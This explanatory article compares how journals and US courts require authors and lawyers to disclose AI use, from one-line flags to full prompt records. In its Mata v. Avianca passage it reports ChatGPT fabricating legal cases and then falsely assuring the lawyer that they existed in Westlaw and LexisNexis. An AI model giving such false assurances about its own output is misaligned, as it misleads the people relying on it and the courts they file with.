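# Process Disclosure and Output Disclosure of AI Use in Science and Law

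## What are process disclosure and output disclosure?

AI disclosure is the practice of telling readers, editors or judges that a person used artificial intelligence to produce a piece of work. Journals and courts began to require it in 2023, and their rules still differ widely in how much a person must reveal. Output disclosure states that AI had a part in the work and may name the tool. Process disclosure describes how the person used it, covering the model, the instructions and settings, what the model produced, and what people then changed and checked.

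The two look very different when they describe the same work. Between 2014 and 2020 the GESIS Panel, a large German survey, asked its members every year to write down why they took part. Someone has to sort such answers into categories before anyone can count them, and von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, tested how well large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could do the sorting. Suppose a research team had adopted one of their set-ups, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o received a few sample answers to imitate. A one-line output disclosure, or flag, might read:

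> The authors used GPT-4o, a generative AI tool, in this study.

A process disclosure, assembled from the details that von der Heyde and colleagues report, might read:

GPT-4o, running on a private European server, sorted 5,072 free-text answers into 22 categories in November 2024. The temperature, which governs how random the model's replies are, was set to 0, and the other settings were left at their defaults. Each answer was sent in a separate query, so the model had no memory of the others. The German prompt (full text in the appendix) told the model to act as a survey expert, listed the categories in random order with one sample answer for each, and asked for a best guess in hard cases. Every query ran twice, and the two runs agreed almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 1 is identical). The analysis uses the first run. Answers for which the model returned no category, or several, were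 recorded as missing values. Two survey researchers had already coded the same answers independently, and a senior expert had settled their disagreements. The model scored 0.71 out of 1 when compared with these human codes, on a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. It did worst on the catch-all categories.

A reader of the longer account can see where the results are weak. GPT-4o gave no category to more than 60 per cent of the answers that human coders had marked "no reason", so anyone studying how many people join a survey for no particular reason should use the human codes. The reader can also see a possible flaw in the test, because the 22 sample answers in the prompt came from the same pool of 5,072 answers used to score the model. That is a small share, but the measure counts every category equally, so a few answers the model had already seen in a rare category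 could affect the score.

The statement "The authors used GPT-4o" would be equally true before and after the researchers trained the model further on 4,048 human-coded answers, although that training raised its score on the remaining 1,024 to 0.87.

### Language models and their errors

A large language model produces text using statistical patterns in the large body of writing it was trained on. The user supplies a prompt, which contains instructions and any material to work on, and the model composes a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), a statement for the World Association of Medical Editors, describes the result as usually "linguistically accurate and fluent" but often marred by bias, distortion and misrepresentation. Fluency is not evidence of truth, because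 the patterns that make a sentence read well do not depend on whether it is correct. The model looks nothing up while composing a reply unless it is connected to a search engine or a database.

Legal citations show the problem most plainly because their rigid form (two parties, a volume, a page, a court, a year) is easy to fill with plausible values. A fabricated citation refers to a case or paper that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline in New York, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and cited what it produced. The judge, Castel (2023), examined one of the fabricated cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. It carried the names of three real appeal judges, but its docket number belonged to a different suit, against the U.S. Attorney General, and its place in the law reports belonged to another case. Several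 of the decisions it cited did not exist either. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that it was and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases, both carried it.

A product name does not identify the model that produced a text. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (June 2026), Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT" has covered several models, each with its own dated releases, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. These releases, or model versions, can answer the same prompt differently. Even a single version may behave differently in a web page and through a programming interface, because the company may add hidden instructions to one and not the other. By this standard, the methods section of the German survey study is incomplete, because it gives the name GPT-4o and the month of use but no dated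 release.

### From silence to a full account

At one end of the range, the author discloses nothing, and the reader cannot tell whether the author used no AI or used it without saying so. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) addresses this by having authors attest in writing even when they used no model, in a form it calls a Model Influence Statement.

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, reproduce a sample disclosure that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, offers its authors: "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work". The sample then lists text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations, and ends in "etc.", so an author who copied it whole would flag every part of the paper as AI-generated.

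A use statement adds what the AI did and where. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a design for software that helps authors write one, asks them for the tool and, where relevant, its version, the parts of the work it affected, the nature and extent of the help, and an affirmation of responsibility. Real statements tend to be less complete, and can be detailed on one point while omitting another. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) lists language editing, translation support, structural feedback and eliciting counterarguments, but names no tool. In *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) name ChatGPT and Claude and add that they rejected or substantially rewrote much of the output. They give no versions, although their paper includes the version among the things a useful statement might cover.

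Process disclosure can be very detailed. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a table based on GUIDE-LLM, Feuerriegel and colleagues' 14-item checklist for behavioural science. The paper directs readers to exact model identifiers, access dates, settings, numbers of runs and complete prompts, and explains how the predictions were compared with people's actual answers. It also states what could not be determined, including the number of parameters in each model.

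Authors can't write a process disclosure without a process record, meaning the saved prompts, session logs and successive drafts. At the editors' panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an audience member had consulted many models over about a hundred interactions and could no longer reconstruct all the models or prompts, even though they had helped to formulate the work. Another speaker, Glickman, warned that when an author tries several models and keeps the output they like best, that selection can distort later statistical inferences. Disclosing only the prompt behind the chosen output would conceal the selection. For this reason, the fill-in template in *GUIDE-LLM* has researchers describe how they refined their prompts, and von der Heyde and colleagues committed to analysing the first run whether or not the second did better.

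Even so, a process disclosure usually includes much less than the full record. The experts who voted on the checklist kept an item only if more than two-thirds of them wanted it. Conversation transcripts fell short of that threshold, so they are optional.

### Who sees it, and who vouches for it

Accounts of AI use differ in who can read them as well as in how much detail they contain. Authors may publish the account in the article or its supplement, or give it to an editor or judge. Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), for example, have authors describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*. Authors may also keep a retained record, which they hand over only if a court, editor or opponent asks for it. Ordinary readers may learn nothing from a retained record, however detailed it is.

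Certification is separate from disclosure. It is a signed statement that a person has checked the work, and it need not reveal whether AI was involved. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* (2024), lawyers appearing before Judge Brantley Starr promise that either generative AI will draft no part of a filing or a human being will check whatever it drafts against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Because one signature covers both possibilities, the judge does not learn from it whether AI wrote any of the text.

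Lawyers in American federal courts were certifying their work long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Peter LoDuca signed the filing with the invented cases under penalty of perjury. A colleague had written it, and Judge Castel found that LoDuca had read it for style and looked up none of the authorities. A certification makes clear who is responsible for a filing, but it is weaker evidence that anyone checked it.

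Authors can combine these elements as they like. The statement in *When disclosure rules are not enough* is both a use statement and a certification, because its author also declares that the facts and citations have been verified. A paper could also print every prompt without assuring readers that anyone had read the replies.

### What disclosure is for

Much of the disagreement over how much to disclose comes from people wanting disclosure for different things.

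Disclosure for credit and accountability needs the least detail. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. It holds the human authors responsible for anything AI helped to make, and warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. A flag that AI was used, with a sentence accepting responsibility, provides most of what is needed here, and a hundred pages of prompts would add little. The framework in *Best practices in software citation* states that reviewers should value the openness of a statement but should not treat its presence, absence or length, on its own, as a sign of research quality.

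A reader with an hour to spend on a long paper instead wants help deciding what to check first, and for that the most important information is where AI was used. The editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* favoured a "functional disclosure", from which a reader can learn what the AI supplied and at which point in the work. The reader can start with the references if AI proposed them, or with whatever they would normally check first if AI only polished the prose. The blanket sample with its "etc." satisfies accountability well enough but is nearly useless for this purpose.

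Another researcher needs the exact inputs to repeat the work. Zielinski and colleagues therefore wanted authors who produce research results with a chatbot to give the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version, so that others could replicate the results and detect falsification. A use statement, even an honest one, does not give enough information to repeat the work. A full account may not be enough either, because companies change and withdraw models. Feuerriegel and colleagues call reporting settings a first step that does not guarantee reproducibility.

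Finally, a record can explain an error after someone has found it. The lawyer who did the research in *Mata*, Steven Schwartz, filed his ChatGPT history only after the court had ordered the lawyers to show why it should not punish them. The history begins with a request to argue one side of the question, followed by prompts such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", which the chatbot answered with made-up cases. This explains the mistake far better than any label could. Schwartz had also submitted screenshots in which he asked whether the cases were real. In May he offered them as proof that ChatGPT had reassured him, but in June he said the exchange had confirmed his suspicions. Because the screenshots were undated, they could not show on their own which story was true, and Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

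A rule can serve one of these ends and fail another. Judge Starr's certificate makes a named person responsible for checking, but it doesn't tell an opponent where to look or provide a prompt to rerun. Some checks do not depend on disclosure. Avianca's lawyers did not know that ChatGPT was involved when they searched for the cited decisions and reported that they could not locate seven of them.

### The first rules, in 2023

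OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first dispute in science was over authorship. By January 2023 at least four articles had credited the chatbot as a co-author, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). That month Nature and its sister journals adopted the principles that no language model could be an author, because authors are accountable for their work, and that researchers who used one should document it in the methods or acknowledgements. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reprints both principles. The World Association of Medical Editors issued its first recommendations on 20 January and revised them on 31 May. ICMJE also added guidance on acknowledging AI assistance in May, according to EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update* (2023), and expanded it into its own section in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

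Courts took up the subject because of invented cases. The *Mata* filing that cited them dates from 1 March 2023. Schwartz admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had generated the decisions, and Judge Castel imposed sanctions on 22 June. On 30 May, before the sanctions, Judge Starr became the first American judge to issue a standing order on AI, according to *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. By the time the briefing appeared that August, there were four such orders. The journals had started from the question of who could answer for a text, so they had authors describe their use of the tool, whereas Judge Starr was worried about accuracy and had lawyers promise that a human being would check the machine's work against the law reports.

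## What must authors tell journals and conferences?

Journals mostly agree that authors should disclose some uses of AI, but they disagree about which uses count and how much detail to ask for. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that 79 of the 84 journals with AI guidelines require disclosure at submission. The journal Science does not require researchers to disclose that they used ChatGPT to smooth the wording of a finished paper. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science requires them to declare the same use directly below the abstract and supply the exact prompts in an appendix or online supplement, and its editors might reject the paper because of the AI use.

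### Short statements

The shortest disclosure a journal can request is a yes or a no. Artivate's *New Generative AI policy* (2026) requires every author submitting to the arts journal to indicate whether they used generative AI. A mandatory "no" has some value because, unlike silence, it can turn out to be false.

The ICMJE's guidance, which many medical journals follow, goes a little further. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the overview of the section added in January 2026, asks for "which tool was used, and for what purpose". The part for authors has them describe "how they used it". It doesn't specify how detailed that description should be or mention versions, dates or prompts, so a single sentence can comply.

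Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) gives authors a disclosure template with blanks for the tool and the reason. A completed version might say that the authors used Claude to improve readability. The rest is fixed wording in which the authors declare that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. The publisher John Benjamins has a very similar template in its *AI Policy* (2026). Like a lawyer's certification, the fixed declaration reads the same whether an author compared every sentence with the data or skimmed.

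Elsevier also advises authors to keep a private record that is much fuller than this public statement. The record should cover which tool and model they used and how, and it may include logs, saved prompts and outputs, and tracked changes that show how they reviewed the text. Authors should be able to produce documentation if an editor asks, but ordinary readers see only the two completed blanks in the statement.

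Conference authors also encounter short disclosure statements. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, has a sample disclosure that ends in "etc."

### Versions, dates and checks

The JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and its sister medical journals, asks for more. Cush (2026), in *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications*, summarises the rules the network issued in August. When authors have to report AI use, the acknowledgments must give the software's name, version and maker, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it, and must confirm that the authors take full responsibility. JAMA's 2024 guidance had an almost identical list, which another journal reproduced in its *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*. The larger changes in 2026 were bans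 on particular uses.

Cush's own article appeared on a rheumatology news site, which JAMA's rules do not cover. It ends with a note that its author "used AI to research and organize this content" and is responsible for its accuracy. The note omits four items on JAMA's list: the tool's name, its version, its maker and the date.

Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, set the rules for the American Journal of Political Science, which they edit. They reject "ChatGPT" as too generic a label and give "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17, OpenAI" as an example of a proper one. Authors who did not record the version must say so and give approximate dates, so that reviewers can work out which release they used. The editors also want to know who reviewed the AI's output, such as the lead researcher, a research assistant or a domain expert. Knowing this helps a reader judge reliability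 more than a promise of responsibility does, because the reader can consider whether that person was likely to notice the errors.

The open-access publisher PLOS requires authors to identify the AI tools they used, explain how they validated the outputs and specify the affected parts of the article, according to *PLOS AI Guidelines*, a summary by the editing company Enago. The details may have changed, since PLOS Medicine (2026) announced updates to the publisher's AI policies on 2 December.

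### Full prompts

The World Association of Medical Editors was early to demand that authors disclose their prompts. Its May 2023 statement calls for the full prompt when a chatbot is used for analysis or to write code, and Zielinski and colleagues want the abstract to mention such use. Their rule for drafting is nearly as strict, since authors are to specify "all prompts used to generate new text". The Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery republished the whole statement in 2023, but its own policy, PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, keeps only the rule on analysis. Authors there must publish the prompt if a chatbot ran their statistics, but need only describe "how they used it", in the ICMJE's words, if it wrote their introduction.

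JAMA's 2024 guidance for studies that use language models, as reproduced in the *Information Note*, requires authors to report the prompts, "their sequence and any revisions to prompts in response to initial outputs". The final prompt may follow several earlier attempts, which show how far the researchers steered the model towards the answer they reported. Authors must also report performance errors in their results and discuss how they identified and managed inaccurate AI content. Someone looking for mistakes would probably find those two items more useful than the prompt.

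Under the journal Planetary Research's policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, trivial results may need little or no explanation, whereas major ones should come with the full scripts and prompts and detailed information about the model version and its dependencies (the other software it relies on).

In October 2026, the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS 2026) began requiring authors who use AI for anything more complex than translation to give readers "the ability to reconstruct the steps taken by the author", including the tools, the dates and the exact wording of the prompts. Philosophy has few results to rerun, and the editors describe it as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding. On that view, the prompts matter mainly because they show how much of the thinking came from the author.

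None of these rules requires authors to publish the model's replies. A reader of a BJPS appendix would see each question but would have to guess the reply or ask the model again. The private record Elsevier suggests, which may include outputs, would be better for tracing an error, but only editors would see it, and only on request.

### The Science journals since 2023

The Science journals have changed their policy on AI more publicly than most. In January 2023, while the Nature journals were asking authors to document their use of language models, Science's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use text, figures or images from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. He classed violations as scientific misconduct, no different from altering images or plagiarising.

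The ban lasted until 16 November 2023. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported that authors could use AI in both research and writing if they noted it in the cover letter and acknowledgments and gave details in the methods section. The new guidelines called for "the full prompt used in the production of the work", the tool and its version. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had thought it "prudent to wait until we have more clarity" about what scientists would accept, and cited changes at the ICMJE, the World Association of Medical Editors and the Council of Science Editors.

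*Science*'s disclosure rules now depend on how authors use AI, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks. Authors must describe AI in the methods section if it generated or analysed data or changed what a piece of code does. They must declare drafting, translation and the editing of data graphics in the acknowledgments. Both declarations must include the model's name and version. Authors need not declare using AI to improve the clarity of the language, search the literature or gather references. *Resisting A.I. Slop* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a January 2026 editorial in which Thorp also exempts editing and reference gathering but requires authors to declare drafting.

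Neither account mentions the full prompt. The journals' general policies may still require it, but an author who followed the Manusights guide would leave it out. In under four years, the advice reaching authors changed from a ban to disclosing complete prompts, and then to disclosing a model name and version.

### Research use and writing use

Like Science, most journals distinguish between using AI for research and using it for writing. Authors describe research use in some detail in the methods section, and writing use in a line in the acknowledgments or in a declaration at the end. Elsevier requires authors to describe research use "in a reproducible manner", with the tool's name, version and developer, and accepts the two-blank template for writing use.

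The distinction makes sense because a model that sorts thousands of survey answers is part of the study's method, and nobody can repeat the study without knowing how the researchers set the model up. Readers can judge an AI-drafted paragraph by reading it, and nobody needs to reproduce it.

Authors usually don't have to disclose AI copy-editing. JAMA, Elsevier and John Benjamins exempt grammar and spelling checks. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, editors of health professions education journals generally expected disclosure once AI had shaped the ideas, structure or scholarly content. Elsevier requires disclosure of "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". An author who asks only for a grammar check may get back a reorganised paragraph, so whether they must disclose depends on what the model changed. They can only know that by comparing the two versions.

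The exemption is harder to apply when authors use AI because of a disability. Elsevier does not require authors to disclose specialist assistive technology if they use it only for accessibility. AAS Journals' *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*, which the American Astronomical Society posted in September 2026, has an author with dyslexia disclose that a language model improved the text, but not why the author used it.

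The astronomers' guidelines also reverse the usual arrangement by requiring disclosure of any AI help with the manuscript, even language editing, while making no recommendation about AI in data analysis or in writing code. An astronomer must therefore report that Claude improved the abstract, but need not report that Claude wrote the program used to find the planet the paper announces. The society does expect authors to be open about their research tools, as astronomers already are for the sake of reproducibility. According to AAS Journals, a disclosure statement becomes compulsory for all new submissions during autumn 2026. The statement should name the tool, but one of the society's own samples refers only to "machine learning tools" that suggested language improvements.

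### Does the division follow the risk of error?

What authors must disclose follows the risk only loosely, as translation shows. Most journals treat translation as a kind of writing, and Planetary Research exempts it along with spelling and grammar checks. But a translation can change a scientific claim, for example by turning "may reduce" into "reduces", and the authors who most need the help are the least able to notice. John Benjamins warns that changes in meaning can be subtle and that authors may miss them in a language they don't know well, although this warning concerns AI editing and rewriting. Elsevier wants someone with a good understanding of both languages and the science to check the output. This is the right safeguard, but Elsevier's template doesn't include who did the check. BJPS's sample statement for translation names the tool, the date and the two languages, but doesn't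 provide the German original, which a reader would need to check a doubtful sentence.

Code can do more damage, since a bug in an analysis script changes the numbers. The Science journals sensibly separate code whose function changed from code that AI merely tidied. Still, reading and running the code is a better way to find a bug than reading the prompt, whether a person or AI wrote it, and Elsevier holds AI-assisted code to the same standards of validity and reproducibility as any other code. Disclosure matters more when authors withhold their materials, as many do. Thorp's editorial, as quoted by Simanaitis, reports that only 69 per cent of 2,680 Science papers from 2021 to 2024 shared their data, despite a policy requiring it.

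Journals and publishers have conflicting rules on using AI for literature searches. Science exempts searching and gathering references from disclosure. JAMA permits AI-assisted searching if authors disclose it. Elsevier requires a declaration if AI selected, collated, generated or edited references, and AAS Journals requires one for any use. Science's exemption seems reasonable even though chatbots have invented many citations, because anyone can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, as Avianca's lawyers did, whether or not AI use was disclosed.

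Disclosure would help more with papers that the search missed, because a reference list doesn't show what was left out. AAS Journals warns that AI-generated lists lean towards frequently cited work and can overlook less visible researchers. Zielinski and colleagues worried that a chatbot might omit sources that oppose its output, and made authors responsible for finding them. Readers who know that the search relied on AI have a reason to run another one.

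These policies divide uses mainly by what AI contributed, which matters for credit and for repeating a study, and less by how easily a mistake could go unnoticed. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2026 review of the rules for orthopaedic authors, found that policies most consistently addressed AI authorship, and it calls the ban on that "largely symbolic". Fabricated references and errors that AI introduces into study data received less attention, although they can do far more harm. Planetary Research comes closest to a better principle by asking for more detail when the result is more important.

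### Uses that journals ban

Some journals ban certain uses of AI even if authors disclose them. According to Cush, JAMA's editors had been receiving more citations to plausible but nonexistent papers, sometimes under the names of real authors. Their August 2026 guidance bars authors from using AI to generate or format references. It also bars them from using AI to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor and online comments, after a surge of submissions from people with no expertise in the topic. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) notes that the guidance explains its prohibitions and holds authors responsible for all content, however it was produced.

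JAMA forbids authors to have AI format a reference list. John Benjamins doesn't require them to disclose it but advises against it because the tool may insert errors. Elsevier requires authors to declare it if the tool edits the references. JAMA's ban addresses a known problem, and editors can catch some of the resulting errors by looking up the references. The ban on AI-drafted opinion is harder to enforce, since a competent AI-written letter need not contain anything false. An author who has broken such a ban also cannot disclose it without risking rejection.

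Other bans protect what editors regard as the author's own intellectual work. In August 2026 the Chinese journal Consumer Economics barred AI from taking the lead in research design, argument, data analysis or conclusions, according to a press report (岳, 2026, *多家期刊发布AI使用规范*). Authors may still use AI for tasks such as literature searches and language polishing if they state the tool, the purpose and the extent. Reiter and Berinsky tell political scientists to avoid having AI draft the literature review, the theory or the interpretation of results.

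Editors can check image edits better with the original images than with an author's statement alone. Elsevier forbids authors to use AI to create or alter primary research images, such as microscope pictures and patient scans. JAMA allows some uniform adjustments to brightness and contrast, but authors must disclose the software and keep the unedited originals for review. An editor who suspects that an adjustment hid something can then compare the two versions.

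### When authors do not disclose

The most influential guidance on penalties comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. The third version of its retraction guidelines, published on 4 September 2025, recommends retracting papers that involve misrepresentation. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the examples, which include deception, fraud, identity theft and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence".

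Read literally, this could cover a sound clinical trial whose authors forgot to mention that ChatGPT had rewritten the introduction. That fits badly with the purpose stated in COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), which is to correct the literature "not to punish the authors". The revision seems to have had a narrower target. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the biggest reason for it was systematic problems such as paper mills, which sell fabricated or ghostwritten papers.

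Editors also have milder options. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out two, a correction for a small error that leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct, and an expression of concern for credible doubts that the evidence cannot yet settle. A correction that adds the missing statement seems proportionate for an innocent omission in a reliable paper. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* also calls for assessing each case individually.

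Individual journals can be stricter. AAS Journals treats undisclosed AI use in preparing a manuscript as fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties up to retraction and a ban on publishing in its journals. It also does not accept disclosure as an excuse for carelessness, so an author who pastes in an AI-written introduction without reading it has broken the rules even if the paper discloses the AI use.

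Enforcement is much weaker than the threatened penalties. Planetary Research will not try to detect AI use and relies on authors to report it. BJPS may retract a paper whose authors concealed their use of AI, but it forbids referees and editors to check manuscripts with Pangram, an AI-text detector, because that would breach confidentiality. Publishers rarely act even on obvious cases. Glynn (2024), in an analysis later updated to cover 768 examples of apparently undeclared AI use, found that publishers had corrected only a tiny minority after publication, and often inadequately.

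Disclosing AI use can immediately reduce a paper's chance of publication. BJPS warns that the more an author uses AI to generate arguments or improve readability, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. An author who discloses such use gives the editors grounds for rejection, while one who says nothing risks only being found out later. Cush reports that some authors already avoid disclosing because they fear biased editorial reviews, and ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked. Journals that want accurate statements would do better to treat them as information for reviewers and penalise only concealment.

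### Nine policies compared

The table lists what authors must include in the disclosure. Most of these policies also hold authors responsible for the whole paper, whether or not the disclosure has to say so.

| Policy and use covered | Tool | Version | Dates | Task or part | Prompts | Checks or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, any use | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Elsevier, writing | Yes | No | No | Yes | No; authors advised to keep records | Fixed sentence |
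| JAMA Network, writing, per Cush | Yes, with maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Acceptance of responsibility |
| Science journals, drafting and translation, per Manusights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| American Journal of Political Science, any use, per Reiter and Berinsky | Yes, with provider | Yes | If version unknown | Yes | No | Who reviewed the output, and how far |
| AAS Journals, manuscript only | Yes | No | No | Yes | Suggested for some figures | In some samples |
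| World Association of Medical Editors, analysis and code, per Zielinski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Date and time | Yes | Full | Steps taken against plagiarism, bias and false references |
| Planetary Research, major results, per *Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Full, with scripts | No |
| BJPS, anything beyond translation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Exact wording | No |

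## What must lawyers, parties and experts tell courts?

In American federal courts, what a lawyer must disclose about using AI often depends on which judge gets the case. The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks rulings and court rules on the subject online. It has tagged 224 entries as requiring disclosure or verification, 522 as suggesting caution and only six as prohibiting AI.

A brief also gets a more hostile reading than most journal articles, because the other side pays lawyers to find mistakes in it. Some judges require disclosure as well, but they differ widely in how much.

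### A notice on the first page

Local Rule 7.2(f) applies to briefs before every judge in the Northern District of Texas, the federal court that covers Dallas. The court adopted it in the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), and it took effect that September. Anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". They don't have to name the tool, but they must identify the parts they prepared with it if the presiding judge tells them to. A judge who finds something odd can therefore find out roughly where else to look.

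A party who files a brief without the notice certifies that it used no generative AI in any part of it. A lawyer who used AI but forgets the notice therefore makes a false statement to the court, even if every citation is correct. In October 2025 Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a Dallas lawyer, Javier Perez, for breaking the local rule and Rule 11. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) noted that the sanction was not for fake citations. According to the Northern District of Texas opinion, *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Perez, who represented the plaintiff, left the notice out of a response opposing summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial.

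A federal judge held in 2024 that the rule covers briefs but not complaints (Law360, *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says*, 2024). A man suing a credit union without a lawyer therefore could not have broken it, even if AI had written his complaint. A complaint sets out the plaintiff's version of the facts, and a Westlaw search cannot show whether those facts are invented.

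### Certifying and describing the checks

In the Southern District of New York, Judge Vernon Broderick's *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases* (2025) require a party that uses generative AI "in the preparation" of a document to disclose that use. A party that uses AI "in the drafting" must also certify that it independently verified whatever AI drafted, including citations and quotations. A lawyer who had ChatGPT suggest arguments and then wrote the brief alone would seem to owe only the disclosure.

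Broderick exempts information that lawyers gather with the AI built into Westlaw, LexisNexis and similar services, so the absence of a notice doesn't show that the research was done without AI. People without a lawyer must follow the rule too. A December 2025 ruling made this point while warning a party about fake citations, according to Yeary's April 2026 survey of American AI orders for the Drug and Device Law blog.

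Broderick's model form, the Southern District of New York's *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than the text of the rule. The signer ticks a box to show who reviewed the filing for accuracy. One option is that nobody did, with a reminder that this violates the judge's rules. The signer then has three lines to describe the steps taken to verify AI-generated authorities and facts. The form has no space for the name of the tool or the passages it drafted, so a judge could learn how the lawyer checked the work but not which parts most needed checking.

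Judge John Cronan, also of the Southern District of New York, makes the description compulsory in his *Individual Rules and Practices in Civil Cases* (2025). Every attorney who signs an AI-assisted filing must attach a certification that states whether they personally reviewed the filing and, if so, describes "in detail" how they verified every authority and factual assertion that AI generated. His rules do not cover cases in which a party has no lawyer.

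Describing the checks is more useful than a bare promise because a reader can judge whether they were adequate. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether its own cases were real, and a certificate describing that check would have made its inadequacy obvious. A lawyer can still describe checks that never took place, and Cronan's rule doesn't require proof.

### Labelled text and saved prompts

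Yeary considers the standing order of Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, in San Francisco, one of the most comprehensive. Parties who draft text for a filing with generative AI must identify the tool in the title or caption, in a table before the body text, or in a separate notice. They must also keep records of the AI-drafted portions in case the court requests them. Kang doesn't require parties to certify that a human reviewed the text, but Yeary thinks he plainly expects that review.

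Kang also makes lawyers save all their prompts, mainly to protect confidentiality rather than accuracy. Lawyers often hold an opponent's confidential documents under a protective order, which limits who may see them. In a passage that the e-discovery organisation EDRM (2026) quotes, Kang points out that the owner of a public AI tool may have access to whatever users submit, including their prompts. Saved prompts let lawyers show that they did not give the tool protected material.

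Kang relied on these provisions in May 2026 in *Litton v. Roblox*, which involves 28 related cases. He refused the defendants' request to add terms about AI to the court's model protective order because his standing order already covered the subject, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026).

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, also of the Northern District of California, gives a broader reason for keeping prompts in her own rule, which she quotes in *Oneto v. Watson* (2025). The rule requires lead trial counsel to certify that they personally verified any AI-generated content, and requires counsel to keep every prompt "in the event those records become relevant at any point". Lawyers who follow it will have a record to produce if a citation turns out to be false.

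Parties to one of her cases have agreed to disclose more. Before trial, each side must search its emails and files and hand over the relevant ones, and it may use AI to sort them. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes the agreed protocol for this exchange that Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered in *James v. Cerebras Systems* in July 2026. A side that sorts documents with AI must disclose its workflow, including logs of how it revised its prompts. It must also sample the documents it set aside and show, at a 95 per cent confidence level, that no more than 3 per cent of them were relevant. A side that set aside 100,000 documents could miss up to 3,000 relevant ones and still pass.

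When a party uses AI for document review, its opponent never sees the discarded documents, so it can't find the errors by reading, as it could with a brief. That is a good reason to require disclosure of both the prompts and a measured error rate for document review, even if a first-page notice is enough for legal argument.

### Bans

Judge Michael Newman does not allow parties to use AI to prepare filings. The current AI provision in the Southern District of Ohio's *Standing Order Governing Civil Cases* (2023) took effect in August 2025. Yeary lists exceptions for information from legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office software. The exception for Microsoft's software, read literally, might allow Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word.

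In *Whaley v. Experian*, the plaintiff admitted to preparing filings with AI, which had invented some of the citations. Judge Newman dismissed the case on its merits and reminded everyone of the ban on AI use, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI* recounts. He added that parties and their lawyers must tell the court immediately if they discover that a party has used AI. Disclosure under a ban therefore mostly means reporting violations, whether one's own or the other side's.

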